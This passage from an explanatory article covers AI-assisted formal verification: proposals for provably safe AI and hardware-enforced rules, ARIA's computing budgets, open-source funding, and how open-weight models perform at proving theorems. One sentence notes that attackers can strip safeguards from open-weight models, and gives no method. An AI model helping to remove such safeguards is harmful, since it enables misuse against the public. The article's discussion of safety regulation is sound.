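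Tegmark and Omohundro want regulation to go much further, requiring developers of potentially harmful AI to prove that it meets safety standards before deploying it, as drug companies must for new drugs. Hardware would enforce the rule automatically. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence (AGI) that has no quantitative safety bounds. A regulator could apply such a rule to a narrow property, such as whether a machine runs only approved code. To apply it to harm in general, the regulator would first need the kind of world model that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt anyone can build.

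### Who can afford the proofs

ARIA expects each team to budget up to £200,000 for computing in every eight-week cycle. A team of two to four people could therefore spend about £1.6 million on computing over a 15-month project, roughly half of a typical grant. Fonseca thinks this is a good time for large verification projects because AI companies are subsidizing the price of their models. If prices rise, he expects cheaper methods to become attractive again, such as types that let an SMT solver check simpler properties without a written proof.

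Volunteers who maintain open-source software could rarely afford to spend that much. Everyone who uses a library benefits from its proof, but the maintainers bear most of the cost. De Moura describes verified open-source components as permanent public goods, which is a good reason for governments and large companies to fund them.

Open-weight models could lower the cost of verification and reduce reliance on a few companies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly matched GPT-5.4 at proving Rocq theorems and cost far less. But Kimi K2.6 struggled with long proofs, so projects with the hardest proofs may still depend on a few companies. Attackers can also use open-weight models and remove their safeguards.

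Dependence on a model supplier matters less once a proof is finished. The proof remains valid if the supplier raises its prices or withdraws the model, and anyone with the checker can confirm it. But when the program changes, its maintainers will again need a capable model, or an expert who can repair the proof by hand.
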